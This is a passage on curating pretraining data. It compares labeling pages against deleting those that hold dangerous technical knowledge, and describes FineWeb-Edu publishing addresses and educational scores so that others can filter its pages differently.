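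Labeling is the easiest option to reverse, but anyone who has the model can reverse it. A company that controls the prompt can add the harmless label to every request. The maker of an open-weight model can't, and may prefer a method that is harder to undo. The main reason to delete pages containing dangerous technical knowledge is that deletion is harder to undo.

Developers can also make it easier to filter differently for the next model by publishing scores and web addresses along with the text. FineWeb-Edu includes an address and an educational score for every page. It leaves out low-scoring pages, but anyone can apply a stricter threshold to the rest. Fan and colleagues were able to test addresses and scores as labels without collecting either themselves.
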